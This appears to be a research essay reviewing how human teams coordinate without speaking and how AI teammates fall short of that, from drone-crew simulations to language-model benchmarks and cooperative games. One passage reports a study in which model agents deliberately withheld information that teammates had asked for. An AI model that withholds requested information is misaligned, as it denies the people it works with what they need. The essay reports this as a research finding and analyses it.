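# What human-AI teams lose without the tacit coordination of human teams

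## What do human teams coordinate without saying it?

Team coordination means fitting together the actions of several people when none of them can finish the job alone. Researchers have studied teams in the field since the 1950s, first in military crews and later in hospitals, cockpits and factories, and much of the coordination they describe happens without discussion. People guess what a colleague is about to need and act on the guess. Understanding this unspoken coordination has become a practical concern because organisations now give AI systems roles in teams. An AI teammate is an AI system that holds such a role and whose work is interdependent with that of others, whether or not people regard it as a member. Many recent ones run on a language model, an AI system trained on text that produces and interprets language. To judge what a team loses when an AI teammate replaces a person,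 we need to know what the person did, including work that no job description mentions.

When a surgeon holds out an open palm, the scrub nurse, who looks after the sterile instruments, puts the next one into it. *Visual mapping of operating theatre team dynamics and communication for reflexive feedback* describes support staff responding to this gesture, and to surgeons who only looked at what they wanted. Staff did routine jobs, such as giving preventive antibiotics, with so little talk that the observers had trouble mapping who spoke to whom. Speech did not always work better than the gesture, since spoken requests addressed to nobody in particular got late responses.

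Nobody in that exchange announces that the last step is over, or that passing the instrument is this nurse's job. Team members also help each other without being asked. In *Adaptive coordination in surgical teams*, an interview study, one team member describes noticing that the scrub nurse cannot quite reach the surgical field and helping her. Such habits can last long after a team stops working together. For *Recapturing the History of Surgical Practice Through Simulation-based Re-enactment*, historians reunited a surgical team that had not operated together for many years and gave them a simulated operation. The members put on their gowns, took up their old positions around the table, joked about shared experiences and juggled several tasks at once with no visible effort.

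These habits depend on the team's surroundings. According to *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, scrub nurses anticipate less well when a robotic system physically separates them from the surgeon, because the team can no longer easily watch the surgeon's hands. Screens partly make up for this.

### Implicit and explicit coordination

Implicit coordination, which some authors call tacit coordination, means adjusting to teammates without discussion by anticipating what they will do or need. Explicit coordination uses messages, plans, instructions or written rules. *Examining the Effects of Cognitive Assistive Agents on Team Coordination* (Begerowski, Waldherr and colleagues, 2022) divides implicit coordination into anticipation and dynamic adjustment. In a no-look basketball pass, an example from *Team implicit coordination based on transactive memory systems*, the passer does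 both, predicting where the teammate will be and changing the timing of the throw as the teammate speeds up or slows down. If the prediction is wrong, the ball goes out of play. Implicit coordination carries this risk because teammates don't confirm their predictions with each other.

Researchers use the term "implicit coordination" in several ways, as *Implicit Coordination Strategies for Effective Team Communication* (Butchibabu et al., 2016) found. Some require that team members not consciously try to coordinate, others that they not communicate overtly. *Adaptive Team Coordination* (Entin and Serfaty, 1999), which shaped much of the later research, instead defines it by whether anyone had to make a request. By that test, a nurse who mentions a missing swab before the surgeon asks about it is coordinating implicitly, even though she is talking, because the surgeon didn't have to ask. Researchers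 call giving a teammate information unasked "pushing" and asking for it "pulling".

A pull takes a question, an interruption and an answer, a push takes one message, and silently acting on a correct anticipation takes none. Communication overhead is the time and attention a team spends on communicating instead of on the task. Drawing on a 2004 chapter about it by Jean MacMillan, Entin and Serfaty, Butchibabu writes that exchanging information uses up mental resources as well as time, and that more communication can overload a team. The overhead can also grow faster than the team, since four people make six pairs who may need to talk and eight people make 28.

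### What members have to know

Anticipation depends on team cognition, the knowledge and patterns of interaction through which a team perceives, decides and acts as a unit. Researchers disagree about whether the knowledge or the interaction matters more. Three of the field's main concepts focus on knowledge, or at least start from it.

A shared mental model is a compatible understanding among team members of the task, the roles and each other. Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse gave the idea its standard form in a 1993 chapter on how expert teams manage under time pressure with little chance to confer. They proposed that each member has a private model of the situation, and that when the models agree well enough, each member can predict what the others will do and want next. The models cover the equipment, the task, the other members and how the members work together.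 A person can be excellent at taskwork, which is knowing how to do the job, but poor at teamwork, which includes knowing who does what, who depends on whom and how information flows. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) also credits the 1993 chapter with this distinction.

The word "shared" is slightly misleading, because team members don't all need the same knowledge. A surgeon and an anaesthetist need to know different things, and a team in which everyone knew the same things would waste most of that knowledge. Daniel Wegner's concept of transactive memory, from the 1980s, describes how a team divides knowledge among its members, who also know who knows what. New information goes to the person whose field it is, and so do later questions about it. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) notes that software teams work this way. Developers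 specialise in parts of a system, and getting anything done depends on knowing whom to consult about which part. The paper also cites a classic finding that, without this knowledge of who knows what, groups dwell on information everyone already has and neglect what only one member knows. Researchers usually measure transactive memory by questionnaire. The one Begerowski and colleagues used covers whether members have distinct specialities, whether they trust one another's specialities, and whether the work runs smoothly.

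Common ground, which is what the parties to a conversation take each other to know, is narrower and changes with every sentence. Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan argued in 1991 that people look for evidence that the other person has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, a process they called grounding. The evidence may be an acknowledgement, a fitting next remark or just continued attention. Much of it comes from backchannels, which are short signals such as "mm-hm", a nod or an emoji that show a listener's attention or understanding without taking the turn. Backchannels have a large research literature. People also try to keep their joint effort low, so a pilot reads back an altitude because a mistake would be grave, but two friends choosing a café would not bother with a readback.

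Grounding can fail when teams are dispersed. Cramton (2001) identified five ways in which such teams fail to establish mutual knowledge: members do not pass on or remember one another's local circumstances, information reaches people unevenly, they misjudge what others will find important, some get information faster than others, and they cannot tell what silence means. The last problem matters most for tacit coordination. Silence in an operating theatre usually means that things are going as expected, but silence from a colleague in another city could mean agreement, disagreement or a broken connection. A team can therefore leave things unsaid only if its members interpret silence in the same way.

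### Knowledge or interaction?

Nancy Cooke and her colleagues disagree with the knowledge account. In *Interactive Team Cognition* (2013), they argued that team cognition is an activity rather than something in members' heads, that researchers should therefore measure it at the level of the team, and that it cannot be separated from its setting. On this view, testing every member's knowledge and adding up the scores could still miss team cognition, much as knowing which songs each musician can play would not tell you whether the band can play together. Much of the group's evidence came from crews flying simulated drones, and researchers later used the same set-up with a machine doing one crew member's job.

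The two camps expect different things when a team's membership changes. If coordination rests on knowledge that members have built up about each other, breaking up a practised team should make its coordination worse. *Team coordination dynamics* reports an experiment in which team members returned for a second session, either with the same people or in mixed teams with different ones, and faced unexpected changes to the task, called "roadblocks". The mixed teams coordinated more stably and adapted better, and more stable coordination went along with overcoming more roadblocks.

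That counts against a simple version of the knowledge view, but I don't think this evidence alone refutes it.

The members of the mixed teams were new to one another, but they already fully understood the task and the roles. The difference appeared only under the study's nonlinear methods, not in a traditional analysis. The same reading fits the hospital trauma teams that Chen and colleagues cite, where specialists coordinate quickly because they share expectations about roles and protocols.

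The view that teams coordinate through shared knowledge has the broader statistical support. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Leslie DeChurch and Jessica Mesmer-Magnus pooled 231 correlations from 65 studies and found that teams with better-developed team cognition worked together better, were more motivated and performed better. Cognition still helped predict performance after the analysis controlled for behaviour and motivation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that team cognition is only interaction. A defender of Cooke's view could reply that coarse measures of behaviour miss most of the interaction, and that correlations cannot establish whether agreement produces good coordination or results from it.

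How to replace a team member depends on whether team cognition is mostly knowledge or mostly interaction. If it is mostly knowledge, a thorough briefing should give a substitute most of what it needs. If it is mostly interaction, the substitute also has to pick up signals, time its actions and adjust along with the others, which no briefing provides.

### Counting pushes and pulls

To test whether anticipation helps, researchers usually measure it with the anticipation ratio, which is the amount of information team members push (send without being asked) divided by the amount they request. A team that makes 30 pushes and 10 requests scores 3. A score above 1 means members mostly receive information before they ask for it.

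The formula varies between papers. Sperry (1995), in *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams*, divided the messages sent to each person by the requests that person made, so 3.3 messages and 2.1 requests a minute give a ratio of 1.57. Butchibabu describes the numerator as total communications. Taken literally, that includes the requests themselves, so the two teams above would score 4 and 1.33, and no team could score below 1.

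The ratio came out of naval research. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian passenger plane after an officer passed on reports that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. In Sperry's retelling, the officer had not confirmed the reports, and the console in front of him showed the plane climbing. The Navy then paid for a series of studies of decisions under stress, including Entin and Serfaty's well-known experiment on adaptation training.

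In *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance*, Green (1994) describes an experiment with 12 teams of five, in which all but one of the 60 participants were military officers. Each team staffed a simulated combat information centre, the room in a warship where the crew works out which aircraft and vessels are threats. Four members gathered information and a tactical action officer made the decisions. Every team played two scenarios of about half an hour, one calm and one crowded with ambiguous contacts, and later played two more. In between, four teams got no special training, four learned to recognise signs of stress and switch coordination strategies, and four learned the same and had a leader who gave short situation reports at intervals. Green explains that these reports were meant to reduce later talk, because members who had heard the leader's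 view would need to speak up only about what differed from it.

*Team Coordination as a Model for Multi-Agent Interaction Training* (Serfaty, 1996) reports that the training significantly improved performance, especially under high stress, and led to a marked shift towards anticipation. Green, who took part at one of the two sites, also found that training helped but could not show that the level of stress affected performance. The benefit of training is therefore well supported, but there is less support for the claim that it matters most under stress.

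In an episode of the podcast MindWorks, Cooke describes good teams that talked less than poor ones because they spoke only about the important parts of a situation. Sperry found roughly the opposite when comparing the four best naval teams with the three worst in sessions after training. The best teams made 7.7 utterances a minute and the worst made 6.3. Leaders accounted for nearly all of the difference, speaking 3.2 times a minute in the best teams and 2.0 times in the worst. Seven teams is a very small sample, and a further analysis weakened Sperry's related finding on total utterances. Still, good teams seem to choose what to leave unsaid, and a leader who keeps everyone informed may help make this possible.

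Expert observers also rated the best teams much higher at anticipating when a colleague needed help. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same observers had given the performance scores that Sperry used to sort the teams into best and worst. People who have just watched a team do well tend to rate its teamwork more generously.

Butchibabu used a less subjective measure, completion time. Thirteen teams of four searched virtual rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them to a drop zone. The players could not see one another, did not speak, and communicated by choosing messages from menus. When any six blue blocks would do, the five fastest and five slowest teams volunteered information at similar rates. When players' moves depended on one another, because the colours had to arrive in a set order or each player could deliver only one colour, the fastest teams volunteered more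 information than the slowest and had higher anticipation ratios.

The study also examined which information was worth sharing. Some messages concerned the blocks still to be delivered, such as where to find the next yellow one, while others only reported a position. The article's headline result is that the fastest teams sent more of the first kind in the hardest task. The evidence is thin, because the p-value of .039 missed the study's stricter threshold of .017, set to allow for multiple comparisons. Still, the idea is plausible and fits a wider pattern. The Association for Psychological Science's *Quality Beats Quantity in Team Communications*, which covers work by Marlow and colleagues (2018), reports that the quality of communication matters more than its amount. The benefit of quality appeared in familiar teams and those that meet in person, but not in virtual or unfamiliar ones.

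### Coordination without messages

A ratio of messages doesn't capture gestures like the outstretched palm, and it is undefined for a team that exchanges no messages, however well the team works. Nguyen, Woolley and Gonzalez (2025), in *Measuring Implicit Spatial Coordination in Teams*, therefore measured movement. They recruited 136 people online, formed 34 teams of two medics and two engineers, and sent them into a simulated search and rescue with no means of talking. Players saw only the squares near them, plus icons for their teammates' roles and positions. Anyone could rescue a lightly injured victim. Seriously injured victims lay under rubble that an engineer had to clear before a medic could help. Critically injured victims could be rescued only in the first three minutes of the five-minute mission, and only by a medic and an engineer side by side.

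The most informative measure was spatial movement specialization, defined as E × (1 − O). E is how similar the two roles are in the spread of their searching, with 1 meaning equally thorough coverage. O is the number of squares both roles visited divided by the number either visited. Suppose medics and engineers each cover 40 squares equally thoroughly and have 20 in common. E is 1, and together they have covered 60 squares, so O is 20/60, or 0.33, and the score is 0.67. The best teams peaked at about 0.67, while the weakest began near 0.45 and stayed well below 0.67.

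Specialization correlated with performance at 0.38. Teams with low specialization averaged 233 points, compared with about 500 for teams with moderate specialization and 506 for those with high specialization, so specializing beyond a moderate level was associated with almost no gain. In the best teams, medics and engineers stayed close together during the three minutes when critical victims could still be saved and then spread out, while the weakest teams did not make this change.

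All 34 teams had read the same instructions and played one practice round, so a common briefing cannot by itself explain why some divided the map well. That gives the interaction view some support, although players may have differed in how much of the briefing they took in. Specialization measures the result of coordination, not the inference behind it, and a team whose members fell into different roles by chance would also score well. Nguyen and colleagues also report that collective intelligence, a group's general ability to work well together, accounted for 47.6% of the effect of specialization on performance. But they computed collective intelligence partly from the share of tasks completed, which overlaps with the performance it is supposed to explain.

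Tacit coordination doesn't always work best, and part of a team's skill is knowing when to stop relying on it. *Building team effectiveness through adaptation*, a theoretical article, proposes that implicit coordination should prevail while a team carries out its task, and explicit coordination during transitions, when the task has changed and old expectations may no longer fit. *Coordination restructuring in team training* (David, 2026), a study of emergency medical teams, is consistent with this. High-performing teams moved more often between orderly and disorderly phases of coordination, and during the disorderly phases they combined standard routines with speaking up and watching one another.

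### The functions a replacement would have to fill

Human teams do at least six kinds of coordination tacitly. Researchers have best measured how teammates anticipate each other's needs. Timing is a related but separate skill, since a nurse can know which instrument comes next and still offer it too early. Listeners also signal understanding through backchannels such as "mm-hm" and other small cues, so the speaker knows when it is safe to move on.

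The other three work over weeks and months. Norm inference is working out a group's unwritten rules from what its members do, what they correct and what they let pass. Psychologists have studied closely how newcomers do this. Socialization is how a newcomer learns a group's ways and comes to be treated as a member, and it takes effort from existing members as well as the newcomer. Maintaining relationships depends partly on social talk, which serves the relationship between teammates and not the task directly, like the reunited surgeons' banter.

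In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), Gary Klein and four colleagues set out what a machine must do to be part of a team. It must first be able to enter into what they call a basic compact, an often unspoken agreement to work towards a joint goal and maintain common ground. It must also model what the others intend, notice when they are in difficulty, be predictable to them and let them redirect it. It must make its own status and intentions clear and interpret theirs. Finally, it must negotiate goals, plan together with people, help manage their attention and help limit the effort that coordination takes.

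These demands conflict. The easiest way for a machine to make its intentions plain is to announce everything it does, but this adds to the overhead the machine is supposed to limit and takes up attention it should help protect. People avoid this by being selective, which requires some idea of what a teammate already knows and is busy with. The list also covers some kinds of coordination more fully than others. Anticipation, timing and signals of understanding appear throughout, and norms are included through the compact, but there is no separate entry for bringing newcomers into a group or for the talk that keeps colleagues on good terms.

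## Do AI teammates tell people what they need before being asked?

Anticipating teammates' needs has been the easiest to test of the functions a replacement would have to fill. Researchers can give one role on a team to a machine and the others to people, then count how often each member offers information without being asked. Nancy Cooke's group in Arizona did this with its simulated drone crews.

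### How a drone crew takes a photograph

A crew of three has 40 minutes to fly a drone past a series of targets and photograph as many as it can. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each waypoint. The pilot controls heading, altitude and airspeed. The photographer sets the camera and needs the aircraft at a height and speed that suit the shot. Each crew member's screen shows only part of this information, so they must share the rest by text chat.

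*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the sequence that a drone crew needs for every good photograph. First, the navigator gives the pilot information about the coming target. The pilot and the photographer then negotiate altitude and airspeed. Finally, the photographer gives the other two feedback on whether the picture is good, and the pilot can fly on. The navigator pushes information by sending the next target's limits while the pilot is still busy with the current one. If the navigator waits for the pilot to ask, the crew may get the same photograph, but the drone keeps moving while they type.

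The group's coordination score for one target is (F − I) / (F − N), where I, N and F are the times of information, negotiation and feedback. Suppose the navigator sends the information at 0 seconds, negotiation starts at 40 and feedback arrives at 100. The score is 100/60, or 1.67. If negotiation started at 10 seconds instead, the score would be 100/90, or 1.11. It would be below 1 if the pilot and photographer negotiated before hearing from the navigator.

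The score measures order and relative timing but not speed, so a crew that took twice as long over every step would still score 1.67. It also doesn't measure whether anyone had to ask. A higher score isn't necessarily better. In an earlier experiment, crews that typed scored lower than crews that spoke over headsets, and Cooke and colleagues concluded only that the two coordinated differently. They did not report coordination scores for the machine's evaluation, so the evidence from that evaluation is limited to performance and message counts.

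### The synthetic pilot

The machine was a synthetic pilot built by the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It ran on ACT-R, a software framework for modelling human thought, and had about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. It read the chat, flew the drone and wrote its own messages. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, it scored 889 out of 1,000, while novice human pilots later averaged about 765.

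For the evaluation, Cooke and colleagues ran 30 teams, with 70 human participants in total, through five missions each. Ten teams had the synthetic pilot and ten had a novice human pilot. In the other ten, a trained experimenter flew the drone and followed a script for giving and requesting information at the right moments. McNeese, Demir and colleagues published the main results in the journal article *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018).

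| Mean result | Expert human pilot | Synthetic pilot | Novice human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 397.6 | 293.1 | 248.6 |
| Pilot's own score | 853.6 | 607.8 | 764.6 |
| Target processing efficiency | 939 | 820 | 866 |
| Status updates in the team | 25.5 | 14.9 | 19.3 |

Crews with an expert pilot clearly had higher team scores than both other groups. The synthetic teams scored higher than the novice teams, but the difference was not statistically reliable, and they did reliably worse than the novices on efficiency at each target. The synthetic pilot had outscored people when its partners were software, but it fell well short of them when it worked with humans.

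The team score did not show this because it combines too many things to isolate coordination. Every team starts a mission with 1,000 points and loses some for time spent in warning or alarm states, for missed targets and for a low rate of good photographs. Target processing efficiency is instead based on the time the drone spends within range of each target before the crew gets its picture. A crew loses efficiency every time its photographer has to wait for an altitude change that nobody prompted, but its total score can still match that of a crew that gets its pictures faster and triggers more alarms.

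There are other reasons not to treat the similar totals as evidence that the synthetic pilot was an adequate substitute. The 44-point gap is about half a standard deviation, and with only ten teams of each kind, the data are compatible with a sizeable advantage for the synthetic teams or a modest one for the novices. In four missions the synthetic pilot stopped interacting even though its human teammates had written to it properly, and the researchers estimated those scores statistically. The novices were also an easy standard to meet, since both groups did poorly compared with the expert crews.

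The synthetic teams' scores fell between the first mission and the fifth, while the expert crews' scores rose over the first four and the novice crews' showed no reliable change. These trends are weak evidence that the three kinds of team developed differently, because the test for that difference was not significant for team scores. It was significant for the pilots' individual scores, which rose over the missions for human novices and fell for the synthetic pilot.

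### Who stopped volunteering?

In Cooke and colleagues' counts, the synthetic teams volunteered less information than the other teams and did not develop. They made 5.5 inquiries about one another's status in the first mission and 5.8 in the last. In the novice teams, inquiries fell from 14.2 to 7.4, as one would expect when members learn to supply information before anyone asks. In the expert teams, they fell from 17.9 to 12.7. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the synthetic teams pulled more information than they pushed, but the counts don't quite show that, since these teams averaged 14.9 status updates, more than twice their number of inquiries.

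The anticipation ratio would therefore have flattered them. It rises when people anticipate well, but it also rises when they just don't ask.

The research group has argued that the human members also stopped volunteering information, at least in part, because a passive pilot changes how its teammates communicate, an effect the group calls entrainment. The published counts can't show whether this happened, since they cover whole teams. These teams gave about a quarter fewer status updates than the novice teams, and one quiet member out of three could cause a drop of that size without any change in the other two.

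People also had to follow the researchers' template when they wrote to the synthetic pilot, because the program could not handle the range of language that people normally type. The navigator had to put the waypoint's name, its type, the airspeed limits, any altitude limits and the radius into one message of full sentences. If the navigator split it up, a message from the photographer could arrive in between, and the pilot might apply it to the wrong waypoint. The instructions also warned against misspellings and abbreviations such as "A=50-200".

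The template makes the comparison harder to interpret. It specified exactly what information the navigator should send, so some of the volunteering in these teams came from the instructions and not from anticipation. It also ruled out the shorthand that human crews use to save effort. Some of the time lost at the targets may have come from writing sentences that a pilot with poor English could understand, rather than from the pilot's failure to anticipate what its teammates needed.

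### When the equipment or the AI fails

A later experiment on the same simulator replaced the program with a hidden person playing the AI, a method called Wizard of Oz, so that the researchers could control when the "AI" went wrong. Twenty-two teams, each with two participants and a scripted pilot, flew ten missions over two sessions. In some failures, a crew member's screen stopped showing information, and they had to get it from a colleague. In others, the fault was in the pilot's behavior, such as asking the same question repeatedly or leaving for the next waypoint before the photographer had taken the picture.

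The researchers sorted the teams into three groups by mission score, efficiency at the targets and the number of failures they overcame. They then counted pushes and pulls per minute, including the pilot's.

| Team performance | No failure: pushes / pulls | Equipment failure: pushes / pulls | AI failure: pushes / pulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.18 / 0.81 | 1.59 / 1.22 | 2.04 / 1.63 |
| Medium | 1.12 / 0.68 | 1.43 / 1.04 | 1.57 / 1.26 |
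| Low | 0.94 / 0.85 | 1.42 / 1.35 | 1.50 / 1.39 |

All the teams volunteered more information when something broke. The best teams volunteered even more when the AI failed than when the equipment did, while the weakest volunteered about the same amount in both cases. The total number of chat messages did not differ between the groups, so the best teams weren't simply talking more.

But the best teams' pulls also doubled between normal flight and AI failures, and their anticipation ratio, the number of pushes per pull, fell from about 1.46 to 1.25. By that measure, they got worse when they most outperformed the other teams. Pushing mostly didn't replace pulling, though the researchers had expected it to, as the idea of communication overhead suggests. That makes sense if anticipation depends on things going roughly as expected. When the pilot has misunderstood an instruction in some unknown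 way, nobody can foresee what it needs, and asking is the quickest way to find out.

The link between communication and success was partly built into the study, because teams could overcome a failure only by sharing information, and the number of failures they overcame helped decide which group they belonged to. Some of the extra pulls may also have come from the script, since in one of the AI failures the pilot repeated a question.

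Volunteering information to an AI can mean something different from volunteering it to a colleague. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues (2021) put 30 teams with a similar scripted pilot through one normal mission and four with failures. The pilot answered questions but never volunteered any information. The navigator volunteered more to the pilot than any team member did to another, and volunteered even more when things went wrong. Trust in the pilot fell over the same period.

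The humans here sent the AI more information as they trusted it less, which looks more like supervision than teamwork. Bhatti and colleagues suggest this too when they write that people may have seen the pilot as automation. (In the paper's abstract, pushing between humans and the AI decreases, but the results section shows an increase.) The researchers associate more pushing between the two humans with more trust, although their account of how that trust changed is inconsistent. We also can't tell from this study whether an AI pilot that volunteered information would have kept people's trust, because this one never volunteered any and was failing at the same time.

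### Do language models notice what a teammate needs?

The synthetic pilot had trouble with a misspelled waypoint. A current language model can easily read such a message, so the template is no longer necessary and the most obvious handicap of the early experiments is gone. The difficulty now is noticing that a teammate needs information and choosing when to share it.

The most direct evidence on noticing comes from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 240 teamwork tasks. In one set of tasks, the team needs something that is nobody's job, and no one asks the model to act. The researchers scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone when given all the facts, so that a failure would reflect its teamwork and not a lack of ability. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took the initiative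 in 73% of these tasks, compared with 16% for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

In one task, the model works as a buyer in a university purchasing team. A supplier announces that prices will rise by 9% on Monday, and a colleague on leave has an order for £18,640 planned for that day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra checked the team's queue, found the order and placed it early, saving £1,677. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times and protected only its own orders. But in a task about a surgery list, Opus checked a colleague's list and moved up a patient with a latex allergy who should have gone first, while Astra never opened the list.

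This pattern held in a closer study of six models. In 88 of 91 failures, the model showed no sign of having noticed the need. When models did notice, they acted in 73 of 76 runs. These figures probably overstate somewhat how often the models failed to notice, because the researchers judged noticing from what the models wrote, and a model could notice a need without mentioning it. But a model that never opened the colleague's list couldn't have known what was on it.

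The three closed models in that study took the initiative in 92% of runs on quiet days, but in only 72% when they had their own work to do and routine messages kept arriving. This is an awkward time for a team to lose help, since busy colleagues have the least time to ask for it. Letting the models reason for longer raised their initiative scores by 8.4 points on average, though one model got much worse because it wrote more and looked at fewer files.

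The same models did better at getting information out of others. In another set of tasks, a teammate has the deciding fact but doesn't realise it matters, and the model has to keep asking until the teammate reveals it. The flagship models passed 88% of these tests. In the terms used for drone crews, they are better at pulling information than at the kind of noticing that pushing requires. All the teammates in the benchmark were scripts or other models, so the results don't show how human colleagues would respond.

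### Withholding and oversharing

Some models don't share information even after a teammate has asked for it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave ten copies of the same model different pieces of information and told them to maximise the group's revenue. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and a public directory showed who held what, which gave the agents the "who knows what" part of a transactive memory. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result. When the researchers automated all the replies, it reached 95%, so it could ask for information and finish tasks well. When they automated the requests instead, it reached only 15%, because the agents still weren't sending what others had asked for. The models' written reasoning included explicit decisions to withhold information.

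Some results don't fit that explanation as well. The smaller o3-mini answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version but did far worse when requests arrived automatically, which could be due to the volume of requests as much as to unwillingness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sent more pieces than its teammates requested and reached 79% of the best possible result. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier. A small payment for sharing helped the models that withheld information, which suggests that the behaviour is not hard to change. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) uses a similar idea in training, rewarding agents for giving or requesting information that helps teammates find the right answer.

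Agents can also share too much. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave two agents different clues to a puzzle about where to place objects on a table. Some pairs could only volunteer clues, some could only ask for them, and some could do both. Pairs that could only ask generally solved more puzzles than pairs that could only volunteer, because volunteered clues were often redundant or irrelevant to the partner. An agent that doesn't know what its partner already has can only guess what would be useful. In the strongest configuration, pairs that could do both did best. These were small models trained for the game, so the exact ranking may not carry over to current models.

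Peng and colleagues also had 30 people play with the agents. Games with an agent that exchanged no information took about as many steps as games with one that could both share information and ask for it, but people found the silent agent more confusing. The number of steps, like the drone crews' total score, did not reflect a difference that the human partners felt.

### Choosing the moment

Useful information can arrive at the wrong time. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested timing separately from content by giving models a finished message and asking only when to send it. They recruited 89 people for 35 unscripted group chats, in which participants planned trips or discussed research. Afterwards, the participants wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped, and marked the best turn to send each one and the range of acceptable turns.

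Models picked some participant's ideal turn 57.8% of the time when they could see the whole transcript, but 19.0% of the time when they saw the chat one turn at a time and had to decide live. Nearly all the serious errors were messages sent too early, with 46.4% of messages coming before any participant would have wanted them and 1.0% coming too late for everyone. The models that showed their reasoning nearly always gave the message's relevance as the reason to speak, and they considered waiting in 0.14% of cases.

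The synthetic pilot had nearly the opposite problem. It failed to pass on information its teammates needed, whereas these models provide useful information too soon. Both lack an estimate of what their teammates are doing and are about to do. A nurse relies on that estimate to hold back the right instrument until the surgeon is ready for it.

People are not very good at this task either. Wang and colleagues had outsiders make the same live decisions, and 39.7% of their messages came too early. They chose an ideal turn 23.7% of the time, slightly more often than the average model but less often than the best model configuration, which did so 32.8% of the time. Unlike a real teammate, though, the outsiders did not know the groups. Participants agreed on a single best turn for only 30% of the messages, but for 77% there was at least one moment that everyone accepted. A teammate therefore has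 to wait for an acceptable moment, but it doesn't have to find the perfect one.

Timing seems to matter a good deal to the recipient. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes an earlier two-week study in which 18 users accepted identical suggestions three times as often at moments they found appropriate, such as after they had expressed frustration, as in the middle of a task. That study looked at individuals working with an assistant, and in a group a badly timed message interrupts several people at once.

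There is less evidence on whether a more forthcoming AI improves a human team's work. The review *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) cites research in which unprompted updates and clarifications from AI systems improved coordination. In *When May I Help You?* (2026), Vitry, Maeder and colleagues found no such benefit when they put 28 pairs of people in an escape room with a robot running GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. For half the pairs, the robot spoke only when someone used its name or it had a hint to pass on. For the others, it responded to everything anyone said, and after 90 seconds of silence it asked how they were getting on.

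The talkative robot averaged 98 interactions per session, against 29 for the reserved one. Neither overall puzzle times nor people's ratings of the robot differed reliably. Ten of the 14 pairs with the talkative robot escaped, compared with 13 of the 14 with the reserved one. Vitry and colleagues report this as a trend (p = .077), but their analysis counts the two members of each pair as separate results. Counting each pair once gives a p-value of about .33, so the difference could easily be chance. We also can't learn much about anticipation from this experiment, because a robot that answers every remark isn't selecting what its teammates need, and a 90-second timer runs out whether a pair is stuck or thinking.

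## Can people and AI keep in step when they act without talking?

Some coordination happens too fast for messages. Two cooks in a narrow kitchen, for example, avoid collisions by watching each other, because they have no time to discuss who should step aside. Researchers study this kind of coordination with cooperative video games, where they can let an AI control one of the characters and measure how the score changes.

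### A better player and a worse team

In *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) used Dash and Dine, a game from Nintendo's *Super Mario Party* in which players have one minute to fetch a recipe's ingredients from a table. Kogut described the set-up in a 2024 Harvard Business Review interview, *When AI Teammates Come On Board, Performance Drops*. The experiment had 110 teams of two. Two teams at a time formed a "firm" and sat in a room with one large screen, so each player had to work with a partner while avoiding the other team's characters.

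Everyone first played alone. People averaged 6.4 ingredients a round, and only 3% of them outperformed the game's built-in automated player, which averaged 7.5. The teams then played six rounds together. After that, the automated player replaced one member of some teams, and everyone played six more rounds.

If solo scores added up, two people would collect 12.8 ingredients a round, and a person and the automated player would collect 13.9, about 9% more. In the first round after the change, the mixed teams collected 8% fewer than teams that had kept both members. The gap was about half as large over the next four rounds and had disappeared by the last. Over all six rounds, the mixed teams collected about three fewer ingredients than the teams that had kept both members.

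The damage was greatest in teams of low and medium skill, while teams of strong players gathered slightly more after the AI joined. Columbia Business School suggests in its account of the study that skilled teams' routines helped them adjust to the AI. The researchers had started from nearly the opposite idea. In *Pre-Analysis Plan for “AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge”*, Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut (2019) predicted that automation would be harder for teams that coordinated by routine than for those that coordinated by talking. Both ideas could be right, because a habit that two people have formed together is hard to hand over to a replacement, while a skilled player's habit of watching and giving way works with any partner.

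According to Columbia's account, people with an AI on the team also became worse at anticipating one another's movements and bumped into teammates more often. In surveys, they reported less trust and effort, and 84% preferred their human teammates, although the whole team earned a bonus for a good score. Teams may therefore have lost some ingredients because of weaker motivation rather than poorer coordination.

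Replacing anyone breaks up a practised pair, so the 8% drop includes whatever drop an ordinary newcomer would have caused. An earlier abstract of *Super Mario Meets AI* confirms that the researchers also assigned new human members at random, which allows a comparison. When Harvard Business Review asked Kogut whether disruption alone could explain the drop, he agreed that a colleague's departure also upsets a team's routines, but said the difference with AI was that the disruption spread to the all-human team next to it. That team had lost nobody, yet its score also fell in the first round, and it contributed as much to the firm's loss as the team with the AI did. Dell'Acqua likewise said, in Dropbox's *What happens when AI joins your team?* (2025), that a new human teammate inevitably causes some disruption. Neither interview gives the size of the drop with a new person, so they don't show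 how much of the 8% is specific to AI.

A player's individual score doesn't show how that player affects their teammates' scores. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, measured the two separately in a game where a person and an agent chase moving targets, and a target disappears once either of them catches it. An agent that ignored its partner scored highest of the five agents tested, but people scored lowest when they played with it. It also took the most targets that its partner was already pursuing.

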